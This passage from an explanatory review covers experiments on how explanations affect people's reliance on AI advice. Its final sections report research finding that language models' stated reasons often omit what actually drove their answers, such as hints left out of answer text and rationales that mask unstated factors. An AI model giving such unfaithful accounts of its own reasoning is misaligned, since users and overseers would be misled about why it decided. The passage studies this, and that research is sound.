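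The arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy, but people who read them did better on questions the model got wrong. They also moved less towards the model's answer in general, with no clear sign that they got better at choosing when to follow it. Unlike participants in a pure evaluative design, they could ask the model for its own answer.

### Turning explanations into questions

*Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) rephrased explanations as questions. In the experiment, 204 people judged whether statements on divisive topics were logically valid. Some got no help, some got an explanation of why the statement was or wasn't valid, and some got the same kind of information as a question.

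One statement was an argument that violent video games cause aggression, because a player had stabbed someone after losing a game. People in the question group were instead asked whether one aggressive player means that anyone who plays will become aggressive. This group was significantly better at recognising flawed arguments than either of the other groups. Business Digest's *Don’t believe everything AI tells you* reports that half the participants who saw the video game argument as a plain statement accepted it, while 70% of those who got the question spotted the fallacy. These figures are for a single statement and come from a magazine summary. MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking* adds that the questions made people want to check other sources.

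A question like this is close to a recommendation, because it directs the reader to the exact step where the argument fails. That helped in this experiment because the AI was always correct. The experiment did not test a mistaken AI, whose question could make a reader doubt a sound argument. She might also be less wary of an idea that she seemed to have reached herself. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of design guidance, recommends the technique but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire, and advises designers to test them with their own users.

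### More work, less advice

Evaluative AI requires more effort from people than a recommendation does. Miller doubts that it will reduce mental effort, although filtering out unlikely options should make a decision easier than it would be with no support. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that people may prefer a simple recommendation, but argues that the extra effort can be worthwhile when the stakes are high and there is time.

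The house-price task took no longer with evidence than with a recommendation, but a newer experiment found a large difference in time. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people to judge whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. The AI was right 70% of the time. People who explored evidence without a recommendation averaged 48.5 seconds per decision, and people who got only a recommendation averaged 28.9. Accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the groups, including one that had no AI.

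Benk and Miller argue that accuracy hides a difference in the kind of mistake people make. They measure how much evidence a person needs before she reports a theme:

c = −0.5 × (Z(H) + Z(F))

H is the share of sets with the theme in which she reports it, and F is the share of sets without the theme in which she wrongly reports it. Z converts each share to a position on the normal curve, with 50% at zero. A higher c means that she needs more evidence before she reports the theme. Someone with an H of 60% and an F of 10% has a c of 0.51, and someone with an H of 70% and an F of 20% has a c of 0.16. If half the sets contain the theme, both are right 75% of the time, but the second person wrongly reports it twice as often. In the paper's example of a police analyst looking for suspects, that would mean twice as many false accusations.

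Compared with having no AI, a recommendation alone lowered people's threshold (c) by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Evidence without a recommendation lowered it by 0.09, which was not significant. People who knew more about the task were better at telling whether the theme was present, but their thresholds were no different.

This supports evaluative AI less strongly than it first seems to. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.06, so the evidence group may not differ much from the group with a recommendation alone. A lower threshold is also not always worse. People without AI were very reluctant to report a theme, and the recommendations made them less reluctant. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether it is worse to miss a theme or to report one that isn't there.

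A system that gives only evidence deprives users of correct recommendations as well as wrong ones. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 35 medical providers made timed decisions about 12 simulated cases of injured children, such as whether a child needed a blood transfusion. They made more correct decisions when AI gave them both a summary of the patient's information and a recommendation than when they had no AI, even though some recommendations were wrong. The summary alone did not significantly improve their decisions.

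The two kinds of support did not differ significantly, so the experiment did not establish that the recommendation made the difference. The summary also organised the patient's information without setting out evidence for and against each treatment, so this was not a full test of Miller's proposal. But he would expect the proposal to work poorly in emergency medicine, where doctors have little time to explore. Some providers used the recommendations to check their own decisions, while others thought the recommendations lacked nuance and could bias their judgement.

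Withholding the recommendation may help people learn, a benefit that a test of immediate accuracy would miss. Mastrianni and colleagues describe an experiment by Gajos and Mamykina in which people learned more about nutrition from explanations alone than without AI, but learned nothing extra when they got a recommendation after making their own decision. Le and colleagues point out that the AI in that experiment was always correct.

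Another objection is that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. Miller acknowledges this risk, but thinks people are more likely to use evidence about an option they have chosen to examine. People do sometimes prefer evidence to advice. When Warren and colleagues first tested their fact-checking task, participants often concentrated on the source documents and ignored the AI's verdict and explanation. The researchers had to redesign the task to make people consider the AI.

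However, people can use evidence and still weigh it badly. In Si and colleagues' experiment, participants read both arguments, and some still chose the false one because it was convincing. Miller intends evaluative AI for experts, who should weigh evidence better, but the experiments on house prices, word themes and disputed claims all used members of the public.

### When the evidence is wrong

Evidence shown without a recommendation still conveys the model's prediction. In the house-price experiment, the prediction was in effect the price with the highest total weight of evidence, so anyone who added up the evidence could work out the prediction. When the model was wrong, the evidence as a whole favoured the wrong price.

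For one house, all the evidence on "medium" was positive and there was strong evidence against "high". Every participant chose "medium", but the right answer was "high". Le and colleagues call this deceptive evidence. The evidence was still faithful, because the facts about the house were true and the weights came from the model.

A false item of evidence would do harm in a different way. Suppose the patient has a 40% chance of basal cell carcinoma, as in the calculation above, and the system then mistakes a crease in the skin for a scar. If scarring has the same weight as bleeding, the odds rise from 2:3 to 8:3, a probability of 73%. The doctor could catch this error by looking at the patient. A wrong weight would be much harder to catch, because she would need to know how often each condition causes scars. If the system had wrongly set aside the right diagnosis at the start, she might never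 examine the evidence for it.

A recommendation would give her another chance to notice the false scar. If the system recommended melanoma but cited a scar that suggests basal cell carcinoma, the mismatch could make her look again. She might also accept the right diagnosis without reading the explanation, and then the false scar would do no harm. Evaluative AI gives her only evidence, with no recommendation for it to contradict. The false scar also affects the evidence for every diagnosis, so comparing the diagnoses would not expose it.

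Fok and Weld's argument implies that accurate evidence would help the doctor even if it didn't reflect how the model reached its prediction. But an unfaithful display can hide a bad reason. If the model relies on dense hair, a faithful display lists hair, and the doctor can dismiss it. If the display instead attributes that weight to the colour of the mark, she has no reason to doubt the prediction.

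None of these experiments varied the soundness of the evidence on its own. Le and colleagues' evidence pointed to the right price when the hidden answer was right and to the wrong price when it was wrong. Si and colleagues showed everyone an argument for the wrong answer, but did not compare sound and faulty versions of the same argument. To measure the harm a false finding does, researchers would have to make one finding false for some participants and keep the case and the other evidence the same.

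## Fitting the explanation to the person

With evaluative AI, two doctors who ask about the same diagnosis see the same evidence, whatever each of them already knows or believes. Other researchers have tried to fit the support to the person who will use it. Three methods do this with different information:

| Method | What the system must know | What it computes | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
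| Contrastive explanation | The answer the person would probably give | Where that answer is better or worse than the AI's | The AI's advice and only the points on which the two answers differ |
| Selective explanation | Which parts of an explanation people find relevant | Whether the person would find each part of a new explanation relevant | The relevant parts, with the others faded or removed |
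| Adaptive support | The person's traits and results so far | Which kind of support worked best for similar people | Advice with an explanation, an explanation alone, or nothing |

### Explaining the difference from a likely answer

People who ask why something happened often want to know why it happened instead of something else they expected. Suppose an AI recommends medication A to a doctor who had medication B in mind. A list of A's merits may not help her, because B may share most of them. A contrastive explanation compares the two medications for the same patient, whereas a counterfactual explanation describes what the AI would recommend if something about the patient were different.

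The system could ask the doctor for her answer first, but people tend to dislike advice that arrives after they have answered. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) had the system predict the user's answer instead. Participants chose the best of seven exercises for a fictional person, such as Natalie, who is 62, does little exercise, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and enjoys indoor group activities.

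The system scores each exercise by how well it fits the person's fitness, goals and preferences, using two sets of weights for these factors. One set comes from an exercise scientist's rankings and produces the right answer. The other models how untrained people choose. To build it, the researchers had 20 people each pick an exercise for five fictional people without help. Each pick showed that the person preferred one exercise to six others, so the 100 picks gave 600 comparisons. A simple classifier then found the weights that best predicted these comparisons. It was right on 69% of comparisons it had not seen, while guessing would get 50%.

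The system next works out where the AI's choice and the likely human choice differ:

difference on a factor = expert's weight × (fit of the AI's choice − fit of the likely human choice)

For Natalie, the AI recommends pilates, and the human model predicts resistance training. To use invented figures, suppose flexibility has a weight of 2 and muscle building a weight of 1. Pilates scores 1 for flexibility and 0.5 for muscle building, and resistance training scores 0 and 1. Pilates' weighted score is then 2 higher for flexibility and 0.5 lower for muscle building. Factors on which the two exercises suit Natalie equally well have a difference of zero and are left out. A language model, GPT-4, turns the remaining differences into text. The participant reads that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but that pilates does more for flexibility. A conventional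 explanation would list everything in favour of pilates, including points on which resistance training is just as good.

### Better skills, but not better decisions

Buçinca and colleagues analysed results from 628 people. Each answered five questions alone, then 14 with support, then five more alone. The researchers simulated the AI's advice, which was right on 10 of the 14 questions.

| What participants saw | Right in the final test | Followed wrong advice |
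|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – |
| Advice with a conventional explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with the predicted answer | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random answer | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the participant's own first answer | 43% | 59% |

(The researchers adjusted these figures for scores in the first test.)

People who saw a contrast with the predicted answer scored 8 percentage points higher in the final test than people who saw conventional explanations. That is less than half a question on a five-question test, and the researchers did not check whether the skill lasted beyond the session. The result is still notable because people in Gajos and Mamykina's nutrition experiment learned nothing extra when they got a recommendation along with the explanation. In this study, changing what the explanation contained helped people learn more.

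They did not make better decisions while using the AI, though. They were right 56% of the time, compared with 58% for people given conventional explanations and 71% for the AI alone. They also followed wrong advice just as often.

The way the researchers created the AI's mistakes may explain this. When the AI was wrong, it recommended whichever wrong answer the human model ranked highest, so its advice often matched a mistake people were already inclined to make. The explanation then compared this answer with the human model's next choice, which was also wrong, and many participants picked the better of the two. Comparing wrong advice with the right answer might reduce overreliance, though a system that could identify the right answer could recommend it instead.

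It is also unclear how much the prediction contributed. Contrasting with the predicted answer led to a higher final score than contrasting with a random one, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). Contrasting with the participant's own first answer, which needs no prediction, did no better than using the predicted answer. However, some of that group's explanations were conventional, because there was nothing to contrast when the participant already agreed with the AI.

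The "predicted" answer was often not the human model's best guess. In a check on 50 new fictional people, the human model and the expert's weights led to the same exercise for 60% of them. When they matched, the system used the human model's second choice but still told participants that many people would choose it. This may have influenced participants, since those who rejected the AI's answer were more likely to pick the alternative if the explanation had named it, even when the researchers had chosen that alternative at random.

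### Showing the parts people find relevant

A heatmap of a film review may highlight "this" and "movie" along with "masterpiece". Someone explaining her own opinion of the review would leave out the first two. In *Selective Explanations*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) designed a system that makes a similar selection from an AI's explanation.

In one study, an AI assessed whether film reviews were positive, and LIME picked out the ten words that counted most towards each answer. To learn which words people find relevant, the researchers showed participants ten reviews. Some participants wrote down the words that mattered to them, and others agreed or disagreed with each word the software had highlighted. A second model, trained on about 100 of a participant's judgements, predicted whether that participant would find each word in a new review relevant. It used numerical representations of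 words' meanings, so it could also make predictions about words the participant had never marked. The system greyed out the highlighted words it predicted the participant would find irrelevant.

In the first experiment, 118 people judged 20 reviews, and those in the selective groups saw explanations based on their own input. They felt they understood the AI better and found it more useful than people with ordinary heatmaps did, but they were not significantly more accurate. People who wrote down their own words supplied mostly praise, and only 11 words on average, so their filter sometimes greyed out useful words such as "best". Those who responded to the software's highlights marked 52 words as relevant.

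In the second experiment, 161 people saw either ordinary heatmaps or selective explanations, which were fitted to the pooled judgements of earlier participants rather than to each individual. With randomly drawn reviews, the selective explanations raised accuracy from 74.6% to 81.8% and reduced overreliance from 44.4% to 31.5%. The advice was right for half the reviews, which implies that people followed right advice about 94% of the time with ordinary heatmaps and 95% with selective explanations. Selective explanations therefore helped people catch more mistakes without rejecting more good advice, which few of the designs in earlier sections achieved. If the AI had been right 85% of the time, as it was in ordinary testing, the same changes in how often people followed right and wrong advice would have raised accuracy by about three points.

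The result did not hold for every set of reviews. Two other groups in the same experiment judged the 20 reviews from the first experiment, and the selective explanations made no significant difference for them. Each group had only about 40 people.

When the selective explanations helped, it was probably because people know which words express an opinion. Filtering out the other words removed many that had misled the model. On reviews that the AI got wrong, the share of highlighted words that supported the right answer rose from 36% to 44%. Lai and colleagues doubt this would happen if the people supplying the judgements knew little about the task, and suggest asking experts.

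### What a relevance filter can hide

Suppose the bird model from the first section identifies a Magnolia Warbler mainly by the spruce branch behind it and only partly by its yellow belly. An ordinary heatmap would mark both, so the birder could see that the model was relying on the background. Now suppose the designers ask birders which features matter for identifying a warbler, and the birders name the belly, the stripes and the head. A filter trained on these answers would remove the branch from the heatmap and leave the belly. The heatmap would still be right that the model used the belly, but it would no longer be faithful as a whole because it would omit the model's main reason, and the birder would conclude that the model identifies birds much as she does.

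This kind of filter is most likely to remove bad reasons. If a loan model relied on applicants' postcodes, and loan officers had marked postcodes as irrelevant, the filter would hide a fact that should worry them.

Lai and colleagues acknowledge this tension between selectivity and faithfulness. They greyed words out instead of removing them so that people could still see everything the heatmap had marked. A reader who noticed that most of the highlights were grey could take this as a warning. The researchers suggest the opposite filter for people looking for faults in a model, which would emphasise the features that people find surprising.

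Even with the grey words visible, participants may have formed too favourable a view of the model. They reported understanding it better when the display drew their attention away from some of the words it relied on. The researchers measured this understanding with a single rating and did not test whether people could predict the AI's answers. The greyed-out words matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to use the model on thousands of reviews, but hardly at all to someone who only wants to know whether one review is positive.

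### Choosing when to help

Contrastive and selective methods change what an explanation contains, while an adaptive system decides whether to show one at all. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) describes an adaptive system built for a similar task, choosing between two sets of exercises. In reinforcement learning, a program learns which actions lead to rewards. The offline version learns from records of past decisions, so it does not have to experiment on users while they work.

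Before each decision, the system looks at five things, which together make up the "state":

- whether the person is low or high in need for cognition, the trait of enjoying effortful thinking
- whether she did well on three questions at the start
- how well she has done so far on the concept the question tests
- which of four concepts that is: exercise intensity, goals, safety or medical conditions
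- whether the AI is right or wrong about this question

The concept has four possible values and each of the others has two, so there are 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 states. In each state, the system can take one of four actions: give no help, give an explanation alone, give advice with an explanation, or give advice and an explanation only if she clicks for them.

The reward combines two aims:

reward = (1 − λ) × p + λ × d

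Here p is 1 if she answers the current question correctly, and d is 1 if she later answers a test question on the same concept correctly without help. Setting λ to 0 trains the system for immediate accuracy, and setting it to 1 trains it for learning.

For every state s and action a, the program keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the reward that follows. It goes through the recorded decisions and adjusts the estimate after each one:

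new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × (reward + γ × best Q in the next state − Q(s, a))

The learning rate α controls the size of each adjustment, and γ controls how much weight future rewards get. When the aim is immediate accuracy, γ is 0. Suppose that α is 0.1, the estimate for showing advice is 0.60, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. If the person answers correctly, the new estimate is 0.60 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.60), or 0.64. The finished policy picks the action with the highest estimate in each state.

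The records came from 142 people who had each made 24 decisions with randomly assigned kinds of support. These roughly 3,400 decisions covered 256 combinations of state and action, an average of only 13 for each. The policies trained for accuracy mostly gave advice and an explanation when the AI was right and no help when it was wrong. Need for cognition made no significant difference to these policies, but when the aim was learning, the policy for people low in the trait more often offered an explanation alone or help on demand. But in the records, people low in need for cognition seldom asked for help when it was available on demand.

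Buçinca and colleagues then tested the policies on new participants, 316 in one experiment and 964 in another. In both, people with the accuracy policy made better decisions than people who always got advice and an explanation. In the first experiment, participants high in need for cognition achieved complementary performance. They were right 75% of the time with the policy, compared with 59% on their own and 71% for the AI. Harvard's engineering school describes the work as a possible answer to growing overreliance on AI.

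However, the system was given information about whether the AI was right. The researchers used this as a stand-in for the AI's uncertainty and admit that it is unrealistic. A real system would have only a confidence score, so it would sometimes withhold good advice or show bad advice. The experiments therefore show how much adaptive support could achieve with perfect information about when the AI is wrong. Even then, people scored below the 88% or so they would have reached by accepting all the right advice and getting 59% of the other questions right by themselves.

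Learning was harder to improve. In the first experiment, the learning policy led to better test results than the accuracy policy for people low in need for cognition, but not for people high in it. Neither group learned significantly more than people who always got advice and an explanation. In the larger experiment, the learning policy had no significant advantage over the accuracy policy in either group.

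### How much people differ

Fitting support to people is worthwhile only if different people need different support. The most striking evidence that they do comes from *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025), which reanalysed data from 242 people in two experiments on loan applications and job candidates. Some participants saw local explanations, which list the features that counted for or against a particular applicant. Others saw "model-centric" explanations, which describe the rules or general patterns behind the model's decisions.

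When the advice was right, people were more accurate with local explanations. When it was wrong and the AI had low confidence, the effect depended on people's need for cognition, meaning how much they enjoy thinking. People low in this trait copied the AI's mistake less often with local explanations than with model-centric ones (11% compared with 28%), while people high in it copied the mistake more often (24% compared with 17%). Cau and Spano suggest that people who enjoy thinking engage more with the details and persuade themselves to accept the AI's answer.

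This result needs to be repeated before anyone designs a system around it. It rests on 133 decisions and is only just statistically significant (p = 0.041). The drop among people low in need for cognition was not significant on its own. The percentages also do not match the paper's regression table, although both show changes in the same direction. The table implies much higher rates of copying in the hiring task, with a fall from about 81% to 62% in the low group and a rise from about 67% to 80% in the high group. Nobody in the analysis received advice without an explanation, so it cannot show whether either kind of explanation is better than none.

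Other findings on need for cognition are weak or negative. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reports one of the two reanalysed experiments, a loan study with 288 people. Overall, people low and high in the trait did not differ significantly in accuracy or mental effort. The contrastive experiment also found no difference in learning between them, but it did find one for actively open-minded thinking, a person's willingness to weigh evidence against their own beliefs. With predicted contrasts, people high in this trait scored 52% in the final test and people low in it scored 42%.

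Experience can be a misleading basis for adapting explanations, even though it seems an obvious one. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether tutors had praised students effectively. GPT-4's advice was right 80% of the time. Averaged over the four versions with AI, the tutors gave the AI's answer in about 70% of the cases where it was wrong, and the online recruits did so in about 80%. But the online recruits were more accurate overall (75.5%, compared with 71.6%) because the tutors also rejected more of the AI's correct advice, which was four times as common as its wrong advice.

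Without AI, the tutors did no better at the task than the others, getting 69.6% right compared with 71.4%. They were also much younger on average (22, compared with 39), so the difference in reliance may not come from their training. But a system that used job titles to decide who needed less help would have given the tutors less, even though they were no more skilled and already made less use of good advice. Text explanations increased overreliance, while highlighted phrases did not. Neither improved accuracy, and people took well over a third longer with either.

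A system can also adapt its tone. In *Assertiveness-based Agent Communication for a Personalized Medicine on Medical Imaging Diagnosis* (Calisto et al., 2023), clinicians received an AI's assessments of breast images in either an assertive or a suggestive tone. The paper reports that matching the tone to a clinician's experience can reduce errors and increase satisfaction. But an assertive tone does not make an assessment more likely to be right, so its value depends on how good the AI is. The bird study also varied tone, and some of its explanations were wrong.

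### What the system assumes

These methods assume that the system has an accurate model of the person, but the models used so far are crude. The contrastive system used one model for everyone, although people's choices varied a lot. The adaptive system split people into two halves using a four-question test of need for cognition, so a person near the middle could easily be put in the wrong half and get support meant for the other. A model can also go out of date. Someone who has learned that pilates improves flexibility no longer needs an explanation that corrects her on that point, but a system with a fixed model of the average beginner will keep giving it.

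The other assumption is that an explanation this person finds more convincing is also right. In the earlier example, the model mistakes thin shadows across a Nashville Warbler's breast for the stripes of a Magnolia Warbler. A conventional explanation lists the yellow belly, the grey head and the stripes. If the system correctly predicts that the birder will answer "Nashville Warbler", a contrastive explanation leaves out the belly and head, which the two species share, and gives only the difference, that a Nashville Warbler would have no stripes. This removes the doubt that might have saved her from the mistake. It also directs her to the one marking the model got wrong, so she will find the error if she looks closely at the breast. The better the system predicts her answers, the more the outcome depends on whether she accepts its explanation as a correction or checks it.

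The experiments on contrastive and adaptive support could not show which of these things people do, because their explanations were meant to give only true facts, even when the advice was wrong. For example, someone who needed to become more flexible might be advised to go running, with the true explanation that running would make full use of her fitness. Buçinca and colleagues warn that a design that helps people learn could spread misinformation if its explanations were false. They recommend showing such explanations only when the AI has high confidence in both its advice and its reasoning. But most models' confidence scores apply only to the answer, so a justifiably high score for the bird's species can accompany an explanation that lists a marking the bird does not have.

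## Explanations by example and in plain language, and how they go wrong

Designers favour explanations that show similar examples or use text because they resemble how people explain things to one another. A birder compares an unfamiliar warbler with photos in a field guide, and if a friend asks how she identified it, she lists its markings. Mistakes enter an explanation at different points, depending on its format.

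### How software picks similar examples

To find similar photos, Morrison and colleagues used the image features that the bird model had already computed. The model turns each photo into a feature vector, a list of numbers that measure how strongly various patterns appear in it. The software compared the new photo's vector with those of the 5,994 training photos and showed the three closest matches. It scored each match by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors:

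cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Multiplying each number in a by the matching number in b and adding the results gives a · b. The length |a| is the square root of the sum of a's squared numbers. If no number is negative, the similarity runs from 0 (no patterns in common) to 1 (the same patterns in the same proportions).

Real vectors are much longer, and most of their numbers don't correspond to anything with a name. But suppose there were only three, for yellow feathers, a grey head and leaves in the background:

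| Photo | Yellow | Grey head | Leaves | Length | Similarity to the new photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New photo: Nashville Warbler among leaves | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | – |
| Greenish-yellow Painted Bunting among leaves | 3 | 0 | 4 | 5 | (6 + 0 + 8) ÷ 15 = 0.93 |
| Nashville Warbler against the sky | 4 | 3 | 0 | 5 | (8 + 3 + 0) ÷ 15 = 0.73 |

The software would show the bunting before the other Nashville Warbler, even though the model could still classify the species correctly. If the model outputs "Nashville Warbler" whenever yellow and grey head both score at least 1, the leaves don't affect its output, but cosine similarity gives them as much weight as the head.

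Something like this may explain why the AI in the bird study correctly named a Nashville Warbler but illustrated its answer with photos of three other species. Morrison and colleagues explain such cases only by saying that the model is imperfect. Even when all three photos show the right species, they don't show which features led to the answer.

Designers could prevent these mismatches by searching only among photos of the species that the AI named, but the photos would support wrong answers as reliably as right ones. For the Tennessee Warbler that the AI called an Orange-crowned Warbler, the birder would see three Orange-crowned Warblers and lose a possible sign of the mistake.

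The bird study does not measure how often examples go wrong in practice, because half the explanations that participants saw were wrong by design. The researchers started with 1,864 test photos, of which the model had identified 1,609 correctly. They then picked ten cases by hand for each combination of right or wrong advice and right or wrong explanation, separately for photos and text.

### Examples that reveal the AI's past mistakes

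*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) compared explanations that show similar examples with explanations that score features. Each of 26 people did one of two tasks, either judging whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year or matching an online biography to one of five professions. They answered 16 cases alone, then the same 16 with an AI's advice. For eight of these, they also saw which features LIME scored as important, and for the other eight, they saw the two most similar people in the training data.

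Each example, unlike the bird photos, came with the AI's answer and the true answer, so participants could see whether the AI had been right about similar people.

| | Income, feature scores | Income, examples | Biographies, feature scores | Biographies, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right overall | 60.6% | 71.1% | 64.4% | 71.2% |
| RAIR | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| RSR | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
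| Right in the end, when the first answer and the advice were both wrong | 4% | 29% | 9% | 21% |

Working alone, participants were right on 61.1% of the income cases and 60.0% of the biographies, and the AI was right on 62.5% of each. With feature scores, they followed more of the AI's advice, both right and wrong, so their overall accuracy barely changed. With examples, they were more accurate than either they or the AI had been alone. Part of this gain came from cases that RAIR and RSR leave out, in which the examples led people to give up a wrong answer even though the AI agreed with it.

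They did not achieve this by copying the examples. Someone who always gave the true answer for the most similar person would have been right only 63% of the time on income and 60% on biographies. The closest example therefore pointed to the wrong answer in about four cases out of ten, which is the nearest thing in these studies to a natural error rate for examples.

Examples helped most when they showed the AI's mistakes, but often they did not show any. The clearest sign of wrong advice was that the AI had been wrong about both examples. From the counts that Chen and colleagues report, this happened in 23 of the 78 decisions with wrong advice and in none of the 130 with right advice. Participants got 20 of those 23 decisions right. In another 33 decisions with wrong advice, the AI had been right about both examples, and participants got only nine of those right.

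Participants also thought aloud as they worked. Some said the coloured highlights in the biographies led them to skim, and one complained that the highlights made them "think less". Examples sat beside the biography, so people could read the biography first. One participant rejected the answer "teacher" after noticing that the biography mentioned the same sort of art venues as the two examples, both of which described professors.

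Chen and colleagues call their figures exploratory. Most of the 26 participants had experience with machine learning, and nobody received advice without an explanation. The researchers also deliberately included more of the AI's errors than would normally occur. Its normal accuracy was 80.8% on income and 75.4% on biographies. If the AI had been that accurate in the study, and people had still responded to right and wrong advice as they did, they would have scored about 81% and 76%, almost the same as the AI.

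Other results are less favourable to examples. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which examples supported appropriate reliance less well than feature scores did, and Haag's pooled analysis found no reliable difference between the formats. One possible reason is that few systems show how the AI performed on each example, and three photos of birds without that information contain much less evidence of the AI's mistakes than three photos with it.

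### Text from a second model

The text in the bird study came from a model designed by Hendricks and colleagues. It takes the photo's features and the species predicted by the classifier, and writes a description one word at a time. It learned to do this from people's descriptions of bird photos.

Either input can lead to a false description. The features may be ambiguous, which could be why one text described the Cerulean Warbler, a pale blue bird, as having a grey head. The species name makes the text more likely to mention markings that often appeared with that name in training, even if this bird lacks them. When the name is wrong, the text may describe the wrong species, as with the stripes in the Magnolia Warbler example.

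Even a true description may be unfaithful, because neither of the text model's inputs shows which features decided the classification. Morrison and colleagues checked the text only against a field guide, so they could not have detected this.

### Why a language model's reasons may not be its own

A language model can explain its own answer without a second model. If it answers first, the explanation cannot have influenced the answer. If it first writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, the reasoning can affect the answer, because the model computes each new word from all the text so far. But the model may also write steps towards an answer that something else in the question had already made likely.

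Suppose a language model turns down a loan mainly because of the applicant's postcode, and the bank asks for a reason. The model generates words that are likely to follow the application and the refusal. Refusals in its training text usually came with reasons such as debt or low income, so it is likely to write "because of high debt" whether or not debt affected the decision. This explanation would be fluent and relevant, and the applicant might even have high debt.

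Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that language models lack access to the process that produced their answers. They add that asking for an explanation can change the answer, and that models tend to produce what users want to hear.

Some evidence counts against the strongest form of this argument. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* compared models' explanations of their own answers with explanations by other models that had given the same answer. A model's own explanation was more useful for predicting what it would do next, even when the other model was stronger. The explanations therefore contain some information about the model that an outsider would not have guessed, but how much they leave out has to be measured.

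### How often the stated reasons leave out the real ones

Nobody can look up the true reason for a language model's answer, so researchers change the input and see whether the answer changes. In the most common test, they ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint almost certainly caused the switch, and a faithful account of its reasoning should mention the hint.

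In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. The hints included claims that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer and that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. The hints changed the model's answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4, another language model, judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence in 69.7% of these cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%.

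Users often see only the final answer and the short explanation with it, so Young also searched for words that referred to the hint in the reasoning and in the answer text separately. This is a rougher measure, but the gap is very large for some models:

| Model | Reasoning judged faithful | Hint mentioned in the reasoning | Hint mentioned in the answer text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
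| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

Across all 12 models, the reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of cases, and the answer text mentioned it in about 28.6%. Someone who read only GPT-OSS-120B's answer text would never have learned of a hint that had changed the answer.

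How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. They acknowledged 79.4% of hints that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of hints about their own earlier answer. This is worrying for decision support, where a user's stated opinion or an earlier message is more likely to influence the model than a stolen answer key.

The rates depend heavily on the method. Using similar hints in 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was higher, at 74.8%, perhaps because the hints were more explicit, the model had changed or the judge applied a looser standard. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways and got overall rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. Comparisons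 within one study are safer, and *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned such influences significantly more often than non-reasoning models.

Few users plant hints, so *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* used ordinary cases instead. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. Other language models then predict its answer for a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without. If the model relied on the first patient's age and its explanation mentions this, they should be better at predicting its answer for someone older. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

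normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, the gain is 0.05 ÷ 0.20 = 0.25. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, gains ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, so the explanations helped but did not correct most of the wrong predictions.

Explanations misled all five predicting models in 7.7% of cases for GPT-5.2, 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5, 7.8% for Gemini 3 Pro and about 15% for the smallest model. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car go straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. Its explanation was that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

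A model's stated reason can also be false about the input. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) tested small open models on choosing among several candidates, such as films, using a short profile of each. The models then generated explanations of which candidate they had ruled out and what its profile lacked. In about 32% of the specific objections, the profile contained the supposedly missing fact. A user could catch this error by rereading the profile.

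Rastogi also tested whether objections that were true had affected the choice. Llama-3.1-8B's stated reason for ruling out one film was that the film's profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence giving a year of death, the model switched to that film, but it kept its original choice after an unrelated sentence about Chilean football. In one set of three models, cases where only the missing fact changed the choice were about 3.6 times as common as cases where only the unrelated sentence did. A second set of models showed no clear effect. A stated reason may therefore be the real one in some cases and not in others, and readers cannot tell which from its wording.

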